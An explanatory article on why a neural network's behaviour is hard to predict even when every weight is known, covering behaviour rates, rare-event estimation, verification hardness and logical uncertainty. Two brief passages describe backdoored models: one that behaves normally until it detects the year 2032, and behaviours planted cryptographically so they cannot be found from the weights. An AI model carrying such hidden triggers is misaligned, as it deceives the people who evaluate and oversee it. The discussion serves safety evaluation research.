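# Predicting a Neural Network's Behavior When Every Weight Is Known

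## Having every weight without knowing the behavior

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its designers choose an architecture, which specifies the operations the network performs and their order. A training procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on a large set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and together with the architecture they determine what the network computes for every input. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score for every token that could come next.

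People choose a network's architecture, but training sets the individual weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A company can therefore have every weight in its model and still be unable to work out from them how often the model will invent a citation. Anyone with enough storage can be in the same position when a model's weights are public. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

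### One forward pass

The computation that leads from an input to an output is a forward pass. A very small network shows what it involves. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons, and one output y:

- h1 = max(0, 1·x1 − 1·x2)
- h2 = max(0, −1·x1 + 1·x2)
- y = 1·h1 + 1·h2

The network's six weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. That last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, the network would compute a single weighted sum of its inputs.

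If x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, the first neuron computes 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and passes on 0.5. The second computes −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5 and passes on 0. The forward pass ends with the output, 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

Bigger networks of this type stack the same steps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict networks from their structure, gives the general form in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) as M(x) = W(L+1) φ(W(L) … φ(W(1) x)). Each W is a table of weights, φ is the ReLU, and L is the number of hidden layers. Language models add other operations, most importantly attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. The arithmetic is still simple, but there is a lot of it. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, with 104 billion parameters used to process each token. At roughly one multiplication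 and one addition per active weight, that makes about 200 billion operations per token, which a modern server can do in a fraction of a second. To write a longer answer, the software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again.

The full computation specified by the weights is the fine-grained model of the network's behavior. It leaves nothing out, and running it on any single input takes little compute.

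### One output, any output, how many outputs

Suppose the small network controls an alarm that sounds whenever y exceeds 0.9. A behavior here is a property that an output has or lacks, such as "the alarm sounds". For a language model, a behavior might be "the answer contains a false claim" or "the code deletes a file".

There are three different questions to ask about the same six weights. The first is what the network outputs on one particular input, which a forward pass computes. On (0.7, 0.2) the alarm stays silent, and on (0.02, 0.97) the output is 0.95 and the alarm sounds. The second is whether any input in a given set triggers the alarm. The answer is yes if both inputs can range from 0 to 1, since (1, 0) gives an output of 1, but no if neither input can exceed 0.8. The third is how often the alarm sounds, which can't be answered without specifying an input distribution, meaning which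 inputs occur and how often.

The alarm region consists of two triangles in opposite corners of the unit square, each with two sides of length 0.1, so their combined area is 0.01. If x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the alarm sounds for one input in a hundred. The same weights produce different alarm rates when the range of inputs changes. If x2 is fixed at zero and only x1 varies, the alarm sounds whenever x1 exceeds 0.9, or one time in ten. If neither input exceeds 0.8, it never sounds.

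The calculation was easy because the network computes the distance between its two inputs. Whichever input is larger, one neuron outputs the difference and the other outputs zero. Once a person has noticed this, they can use geometry to predict the network's behavior without trying any inputs. But the list of six weights doesn't include this description, so a reader has to find it. Nobody has found a similar description for a whole language model.

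Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the general problem for a model, a formally specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output. Write M for the network, D for the input distribution and B for the behavior. The behavior rate is

p = Pr[M(x) has property B], with x drawn from D.

If a network gives one definite output per input and the set of possible inputs is finite, p is the sum of the probabilities D(x) of all inputs x for which M(x) has the property. Computing p takes one forward pass and one check per input. If D gives every input in the set a nonzero probability, p is above zero exactly when at least one input produces the behavior.

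There are too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. By comparison, the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and accepts up to 1,048,576 of them at once, so the number of possible inputs of that length has about five and a half million digits. Most such prompts are gibberish, and a realistic D would give them almost no probability, but even two plausible choices at each position would leave about 10^301 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

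A shortcut like the one for the alarm would avoid the sum, but results from complexity theory indicate that no efficient shortcut works for all networks. Until someone does the computation, a person who knows the weights and D can still be unsure of p, even though the weights and D determine it. Philosophers and mathematicians call this logical uncertainty.

### Why small rates matter

A modest test will reveal a behavior if its rate p is large, but much of the research concerns behaviors so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably miss them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, and note that such events eventually become certain when a model is used on a large enough scale. At a rate of one in a billion, a model that answers a billion queries a day will show the behavior once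 a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the real traffic at billions of queries a day.

A low rate of bad behavior on one distribution of prompts also may not hold on another. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its rate of bad behavior could be practically zero on prompts from 2026 and close to one on prompts from 2032. A developer who reports a rate has always chosen a distribution D, often without writing it down.

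A language model's scores define a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random from these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is; at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton study the temperature-0 case, where each input has one output. At higher temperatures each input x has its own probability r(x) of leading to the behavior, and p is the average of r(x) over D. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) instead holds a single input fixed and estimates the probability that the model's reply has a rare property.

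If a behavior appears in one of every thousand responses, it may be that one prompt in a thousand always produces it, in which case a filter on prompts might remove it. Or every prompt may produce it once in a thousand tries, and then no filter on prompts will help. Angell and colleagues argue that current safety evaluations look for harmful inputs and neglect this second possibility.

### What the weights leave open

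The input distribution D is the largest of several things missing from the weights. Operators usually place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. They also set the temperature and may connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a terminal, whose output becomes further input. When the model uses tools, D depends partly on the model itself, because its earlier actions affect the input it receives next. Some behaviors also depend on facts outside the computer. For example, whether an answer contains a false claim depends on the world as well as the network.

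The software around a model, often called the harness, can greatly affect how well the model performs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two sets of runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on simple puzzle games. The model scored 13.3% with the benchmark's official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarize old material instead of dropping it. OpenAI had a reason to publish this comparison, because it was recommending its own programming interface to customers. Still, the weights were the same in both sets of runs, so a person who knew only the weights could not have known which score to expect.

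The same weights and input can produce different outputs because computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. In an experiment for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should have produced the same answer every time, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the server processed requests in batches, and the batch size changed the order of the additions. With routines that kept the order constant, all 1,000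 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, traced the same sort of effect to near-ties between the highest-scoring tokens. They ran models at temperature 0 in two common 16-bit number formats and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats, depending on the model and the test. On one small model, the typical gap between the top two tokens' scores was around 0.00001 where the outputs first differed, compared with 5.9 for prompts whose outputs agreed. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single different token can lead to a very different answer.

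The effect of rounding on a behavior rate depends on the behavior. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that one model wrote exactly the same text in both formats for only 26.2% of problems, but the two programs either both passed or both failed for 97.6%. On school mathematics, the same model's answer switched between right and wrong for 19% of prompts. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, and recorded a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest. That contest has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect on the score. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Rounding makes individual outputs hard to predict, but it usually has much less effect on the average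 over many inputs.

Finally, a user may not be running the weights they think they are. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers can put a new version behind an old model name without announcing it. "Fully known" therefore fairly describes a network whose weights someone holds, but not the deployed system, which also includes the instructions, settings, tools, software and hardware, and the people who use it.

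### Counting without deriving

These missing details do not account for the whole difficulty. *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano's August 2026 post announcing a return to lead the Alignment Research Center, gives an example where they hardly matter. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a high proportion of math problems generated at random from a simple distribution. D is explicit here and B is easy to check, so anyone can measure p by running the model and counting correct answers. But nobody can derive p from the weights by analyzing how the model works.

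For this rate, counting works well. If the model solved 900 of 1,000 problems, the estimate would be 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point. But the count doesn't explain why the model succeeds, so, as Christiano argues, nobody knows which changes to the input distribution would make it stop. He contrasts this with mathematics and physics. Simulated billiard balls may unexpectedly favor one side of the table, but in essentially every such case people have eventually found an explanation that roughly reproduces the result. He believes that neural networks differ from such systems only in complexity, but thinks there is a less than even chance that explanations can be found using not much more compute than training. ARC's published success so far is with untrained networks, whose weights are random.

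People who need an answer now rely on coarse estimates, predictions that take less work and leave out most of the network's computation. A behavioral generalization extends a pattern in observed outputs to a whole class of situations, as when a tester who has watched a model refuse 500 requests for malware expects it to refuse the next one. Sampling methods for rare behaviors draw more heavily from cases where the behavior is more likely, then correct the count for this bias. An interpretability abstraction is a simplified account of the internal computation, such as "this network measures the distance between its inputs". A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from the network's structure without sampling any outputs. For example, the alarm's rate of one in a hundred came from the area of two triangles.

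## Why the behavior cannot in general be computed from the weights

Finding the alarm network's rate took only a little geometry, because its weights happen to compute a distance. Computer scientists show that no efficient method can do the same for every network by translating a problem they already believe to be hard into a network. A fast way to predict the network would then give a fast way to solve the original problem.

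The usual starting point is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It gives a formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". An example with two clauses is

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3).

The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. One solution here is to set x1 to true and the other two to false. A formula with k variables has 2^k assignments, and on the hardest formulas every known method takes time that grows exponentially with k.

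### NP, #P and PP

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call such methods efficient, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems they can solve.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof, and checking it takes one pass through the clauses. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, as 3-SAT is. Researchers generally assume that P and NP differ, which means that no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-complete problem. The hardness results below rest on this assumption or closely related ones.

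#P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. PP, short for "probabilistic polynomial time", contains majority problems, such as whether at least half of all assignments satisfy it. For a neural network, NP corresponds to asking whether any input produces a behavior, #P to asking for the exact behavior rate, and PP to asking whether the rate passes a limit.

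### Turning a formula into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to translate any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. To negate a variable x, the network computes 1 − x. Each clause becomes a small gadget with a single ReLU. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the clause's three entries, the gadget computes

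1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three entries are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one entry is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1, however many entries are 1. The network's output y is the sum of the clause gadgets' outputs. With n clauses, y reaches n only if every clause holds.

In the two-clause example, write s for the number of true variables, x1 + x2 + x3. The first gadget simplifies to 1 − max(0, 1 − s) and the second to 1 − max(0, s − 2). The eight possible inputs then give these outputs:

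| True variables (s) | Number of inputs | First clause | Second clause | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let the behavior be "the output equals 2". Six of the eight inputs produce it, so if all eight are equally likely, p = 3/4.

Anyone can check eight inputs by hand, but a 3-SAT formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses becomes a network that has only 1,200 ReLUs and 2^300 possible inputs, or about 10^90. Building the network takes hardly longer than writing down the formula. A fast method for deciding whether some input to a given ReLU network produces a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

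### Inputs between true and false

So far the inputs could only be 0 or 1, but real networks also accept numbers in between. If every variable is 1/2, every negated variable is also 1/2, so each clause adds up to 1.5 and each gadget outputs 1. The network then reaches its maximum even if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by adding a gadget for each variable, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small number. They required its output to be at most ε and believed that only values of x close to 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 passes. For example, both terms are zero at x = 1/2. They made the translation work by replacing the gadget with max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2, which equals zero only when x is exactly 0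 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem belongs to NP. An input that produces the behavior is the obvious short proof of a "yes", but Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that such an input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on (passing their sum through) and which are off (outputting zero). Once that list is fixed, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and linear programming, a standard technique, can find a suitable input or rule one out in polynomial time.

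The difficulty therefore comes from the number of on-off patterns, which can reach 2^n for n ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time method. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) confirms that the problem is in P when the network has no nonlinear step.

Apart from that, simplifying the network helps very little. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

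### Counting and thresholds

Besides finding one input that produces a behavior, a developer wants to know how often the behavior occurs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the violation rate, the share of allowed inputs on which a network breaks a stated rule. This is the behavior rate p when all allowed inputs are equally likely. The paper assumes a finite grid of inputs, which any computer's number format provides.

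The translation from 3-SAT pairs each satisfying assignment with exactly one violating input, so counting violations also counts satisfying assignments. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete, and Marzari and colleagues concluded that counting violations is too, which makes computing the exact violation rate #P-hard. The proof relies on this one-to-one pairing because NP-completeness alone does not prove that the counting version of a problem is #P-complete.

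A developer might settle for knowing whether the rate is below some limit. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a version of this problem is PP-complete. The problem is to decide whether more than a chosen share of the inputs near a given example receive the correct label.

Checking whether the fraction of inputs with some property exceeds a threshold can reveal whether a single rare input exists. Take a formula with k variables and add one new variable z to every clause. All 2^k assignments with z true satisfy the new formula, and they are exactly half of the total. An assignment with z false satisfies the new formula if and only if it also satisfies the original. So more than half of the assignments satisfy the new formula exactly when the original has a solution.

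Threshold questions can also be used to find the exact count. With 300 variables there are between 0 and 2^300 satisfying assignments, and each answer to "are there more than this many?" can halve the remaining range, so about 300 answers are enough.

### Networks four neurons wide

The translation from 3-SAT uses a separate input for each variable, so the networks get wider as the formulas get longer. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 largely rule out the possibility that keeping networks very narrow, with only a few neurons in each layer, would make them easy to predict however deep they are.

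*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The proof encodes an assignment of true and false values in the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The layers read one digit at a time and check the clauses. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid codes, which are necessary because the network's output can't jump suddenly as the input changes. Another gadget outputs zero only for inputs very close to one of the 2^k valid codes for k variables, so that numbers in between aren't accepted as solutions.

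The problem is in P at width 1. It remains open at widths 2 and 3 when the inputs can be any number from 0 to 1. The paper's #P and PP results hold at width 3, but only if the inputs are restricted to the valid codes.

In November, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, reached the same NP-completeness result at width 4 by a different route, for any input region with flat sides and no dents, such as a box. They built a width-4 network that imitates an arbitrary computer program when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. With no limit on the number of repetitions, whether the network ever reaches a given set of outputs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This result requires exact arithmetic, because the construction uses the endless digits of a number as memory. A physical computer keeps only a limited number of digits,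 so its network must eventually repeat an earlier state. In principle, running the network until it repeats would answer the question, though that might take far too long.

### What sampling can and cannot avoid

None of this stops anyone from estimating a rate by running the network on random inputs. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples needed for the estimate to fall within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ:

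n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 18,445 runs. This number does not depend on how many weights or possible inputs the network has, so the network with 2^300 inputs needs no more samples than the one with eight, provided that the inputs are drawn independently from the right distribution.

This is how researchers usually get around the counting result. For example, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that computing the exact rate is #P-hard for networks that control an agent using a memory of past events. They then estimate the rate by sampling, with a fixed margin of error. Huang and colleagues likewise replace their PP-complete question with a statistical test, which they ran on networks of more than 100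 layers. The exact question is hard partly because the true share may miss the threshold by a single input out of 2^300. A statistical test does not have to settle such close cases, because it is allowed to get them wrong occasionally.

A margin of one percentage point is too wide to distinguish a tiny rate from zero. If exactly one assignment satisfies a formula with 300 variables, the behavior rate is 2^-300, and 18,445 samples will almost certainly contain no hits. They would also contain none if the formula had no solution, and an estimate of "between 0 and 1%" would be correct in both cases.

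For rare behaviors a developer would want a relative error instead, such as an estimate within a factor of two of the truth. But any method that guarantees this must return zero when p is zero and a positive number otherwise, so it must also decide whether the formula has a solution. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) states that no efficient randomized method can guarantee a small relative error for all networks unless NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized methods can solve with a limited chance of missing a "yes", and researchers generally assume that it is smaller than NP. The limit applies to every kind of sampling, including importance sampling, which draws more often from inputs where the behavior is likely, though such methods may still do well on many networks.

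### Hard networks and trained networks

These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, and the proofs use networks built to encode a puzzle. A network trained to recognize road signs may be much easier to analyze. Similarly, 3-SAT solvers often handle large formulas from practical problems quickly.

In an early example, Katz and colleagues, who proved the hardness result, also wrote a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about all inputs in a region or else find a counterexample. They ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 on-off patterns. It proved several properties, for instance that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The program did not have to try both states of every ReLU, because many of them did not matter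 for the proofs.

Later verifiers mostly calculate bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main kinds. The alarm network is small enough to show how they differ. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 0.8, and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.9. The crudest method tracks a separate range for each neuron. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 0.8, so the method gives an upper bound of 1.6 on their sum, which is correct but too loose to prove the property.

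A better method bounds each ReLU by a straight line and tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs. With d = x1 − x2, the first neuron is at most 0.5d + 0.4 and the second at most −0.5d + 0.4. Adding the two bounds cancels the d terms and leaves 0.8, which is the true maximum, so the alarm can't sound.

On larger networks even these bounds are often too loose. The verifier can then pick a ReLU, treat "on" and "off" as separate cases and bound each one, repeating this until it has covered every case or run out of time. This method, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer for a ReLU network if given unlimited time, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

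The number of ReLUs that can switch within the region matters more than the total. If a network has a million ReLUs but only 20 can switch within a small region, there are at most 2^20 on/off patterns, or about a million, to check. This helps explain why verifiers do best on local robustness, the property that an image keeps its label when its pixels change slightly. Many more ReLUs can switch when a claim covers all possible images.

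Researchers measure progress in neural network verification through an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with eleven teams. The same program, α,β-CROWN, won both years. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The organizers allow at most six hours for a whole set of problems, or 3.6 minutes each for a set of 100. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem after seven years of competition.

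*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can check local robustness in networks with more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult. Memory is one limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two GPUs and obtained a complete proof for a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. They found that during branch and bound, most of the memory held the adjustable slopes of the straight-line bounds, which the program stores separately for each neuron, not the weights.

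Methods that count violations can't handle networks as large as methods that look for one can. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter keeps splitting the input space in half until each piece contains only violations or none. On a toy network with two inputs, it found 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, a rate of 87.7%, but it couldn't handle moderately large networks. Baluta and colleagues' 2019 program handled only binarized networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1. It guaranteed a small relative error for networks with up to about 50,000 parameters, and it finished 97.1% of its 1,056 problems within 24 hours each. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a method to be slow on some networks.

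Counting violations can still be more useful than checking whether any exist, because realistic networks often have some, and a count shows how common they are. Huang and colleagues cite a result for a well-trained image classifier in which more than 90% of the regions tested contained a misclassified image, even though the allowed change was only 2/255.

Large language models are harder to verify, both because of their size and because their forbidden outputs can be hard to specify. A verifier needs a precise description of the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, usually written as inequalities between numbers. "Every pixel changes by at most 1/255 and the label stays the same" is easy to write this way. Nobody knows how to do the same for "the answer contains a false claim", so even a perfect verifier couldn't check for it.

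Most verifiers are also built for exact arithmetic, but computers round, and across a whole network the rounding errors can be large enough to invalidate a proof. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. Its output should never decrease as its input grows, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a very slightly larger input gives about 0.93749994.

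One remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of them, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. The competition's organizers have had to deal with rounding too. They used to accept counterexamples that slightly missed the stated conditions, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. In 2026 they tightened the rules so that such a near miss no longer counts against another verifier's proof.

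Verifiers succeed on some trained networks, so those networks are much easier to analyze than the worst case, at least for simple properties in small regions. This doesn't mean that every network people encounter in practice is easy to analyze. Under standard assumptions, someone can use cryptography to plant a behavior in a network that cannot be found efficiently, even with access to all the weights. Nobody yet knows how often ordinary training produces behaviors that are equally hard to find.

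## Probabilities for facts the weights already settle

Suppose someone has a network's weights and a yes-or-no question to give it. The software runs at temperature 0 and adds numbers in a fixed order, so the network will give the same answer every time. Before anyone runs it, the person puts the probability of a yes at 0.3. This is odd, because nothing about the answer is left to chance. It is as fixed as the 87,653rd digit of π, an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which points out that ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about such facts.

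The argument against 0.3 has three premises:

- **Coherence.** If A logically implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
- **Known weights.** The person is certain of the weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic. Call all of this A, so Pr(A) = 1.
- **Determinism.** A logically implies the answer. Either A implies "yes" or A implies "no".

Pr(yes) has to be 1 if A implies "yes" and 0 if A implies "no". A coherent person therefore has to choose the correct value before doing any arithmetic. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

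A person can predict a single short answer by running the network. But the argument also applies to questions that nobody has the computing power to settle. For example, a network can be built from a 3-SAT formula with 300 variables so that some input brings it to its maximum output exactly when the formula has a solution. The weights determine whether such an input exists, so a person with coherent probabilities who has read the weights must already be certain whether the formula has a solution.

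Coherence is the premise that has to go, because a reasoner with limited computing time can't be expected to respect every implication before working it out. Some philosophers keep full coherence as a standard for an ideally rational mind, but it gives no usable advice to a person who can't finish the calculation. The other premises hold. Any program that always gives the same output for the same input is deterministic. The person can read the weights from a file, and a slight worry that the file is corrupted could not justify a probability like 0.3. Running the network would also remove the uncertainty without revealing anything new about the weights.

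The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of personal probability in the 1920s and 1930s, treated probabilities as prices. A person who gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if the answer is yes. If the person's prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose them money.

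A bookmaker needs only one bet to guarantee a profit from someone who gives a yes answer a probability of 0.3. If the network will answer no, the bookmaker sells them a ticket that pays if the answer is yes. If it will answer yes, the bookmaker buys that ticket from them. But the bookmaker has to have run the network to know which to do. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the objection that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the customer doesn't. A bookmaker with no more computing time than the customer couldn't tell which side of the bet to take.

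### Hacking and Good

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking took up the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed to fix this by replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Coherence then requires Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the person knows that A implies B.

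By this standard, someone who hasn't run the network can give 0.3 to "yes" and 0.7 to "no", but they could just as well give 0.9 to "yes". Once they have seen the answer, they have to switch to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't settle what the probabilities should be while an implication is only suspected.

The British statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, and illustrated it with computer chess. The position determines the result of perfect play, but a program's estimate of that result changes as it searches further ahead.

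The alarm network, which sounds when its two inputs differ by more than 0.9, shows the same thing in a few steps. Suppose a person has the input (0.02, 0.97) written in front of them and knows that the alarm sounds for 1% of inputs spread evenly over the unit square. Before looking closely at the numbers, they might say 1%. They then notice that the first number is below 0.1. The alarm sounds for 5% of such inputs, so they raise their estimate to 5%. When they notice that the second number is above 0.9, they raise it to 50%, because the alarm sounds for half of the inputs in that corner of the square. Finally they subtract, get 0.95, and are certain that the alarm sounds. They had all the information from the start, and their estimate changed only because they did more work with it.

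### Unknown inputs and unfinished calculations

A person predicting a network often has two kinds of uncertainty at once. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the program has empirical uncertainty about the output if the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and logical uncertainty if they haven't worked out what the program does. The observer can remove logical uncertainty by thinking or computing, but has to look at the coin to remove empirical uncertainty.

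For the alarm network with evenly spread inputs, the calculation is finished and gives a behavior rate of exactly 1%. Someone who gives a 1% chance that the next input will sound the alarm is unsure only about what that input will be. Someone predicting what a language model will do with a known prompt is unsure only about the result of the computation, but if a stranger is about to type the prompt, the predictor is unsure about both the prompt and the result.

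One formula covers all three cases. Let q(x) be the person's probability, before running the network, that its output on x will have the behavior. Their probability that the next output will have it is

the sum over all inputs x of D(x) · q(x),

where D(x) is the probability that they give to x arriving. If they had already run the network on every input, each q(x) would be 0 or 1 and the sum would equal the behavior rate under D.

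Suppose 90% of prompts are of a familiar type, for which the person sets q at 0.001, and 10% are of a new type, for which they set it at 0.3. The total is 0.0009 + 0.03, or about 3%. If logs of incoming prompts showed that only 2% were of the new type, the total would fall to about 0.7%. But more logs would not show whether 0.3 was a good estimate for the new prompts. Someone would have to run the network on some of them or analyze it in another way.

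The figure of 0.3 is ambiguous. The person may expect about three in ten of the new prompts to produce the behavior, or they may think there is a 30% chance that a shared flaw makes all of them produce it and a 70% chance that none will. The probability for the next output is the same in both cases, but in the second, a single run would show whether all the new prompts produce the behavior or none do.

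Logical uncertainty also arises when an AI system makes predictions about itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about the probabilities it would assign to other statements. Its data and the query determine whether the statements about its own probabilities are true, so giving one a probability between 0 and 1 reflects only a lack of computation. The paper calls this computational uncertainty.

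### A market in unproved statements

Hacking's and Good's ideas allow intermediate probabilities but don't determine which ones to use. Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, revised the bookmaker argument by limiting the bookmaker's computing time, and called their method logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

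The method treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A process slowly publishes proved statements. For a network, this could be a server that works through a queue of runs and reports each result. Meanwhile, traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader can look at all the prices so far, but the time it takes to choose its trades for day n can grow at most polynomially with n.

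A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" here means consistent with everything proved so far and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit its prices.

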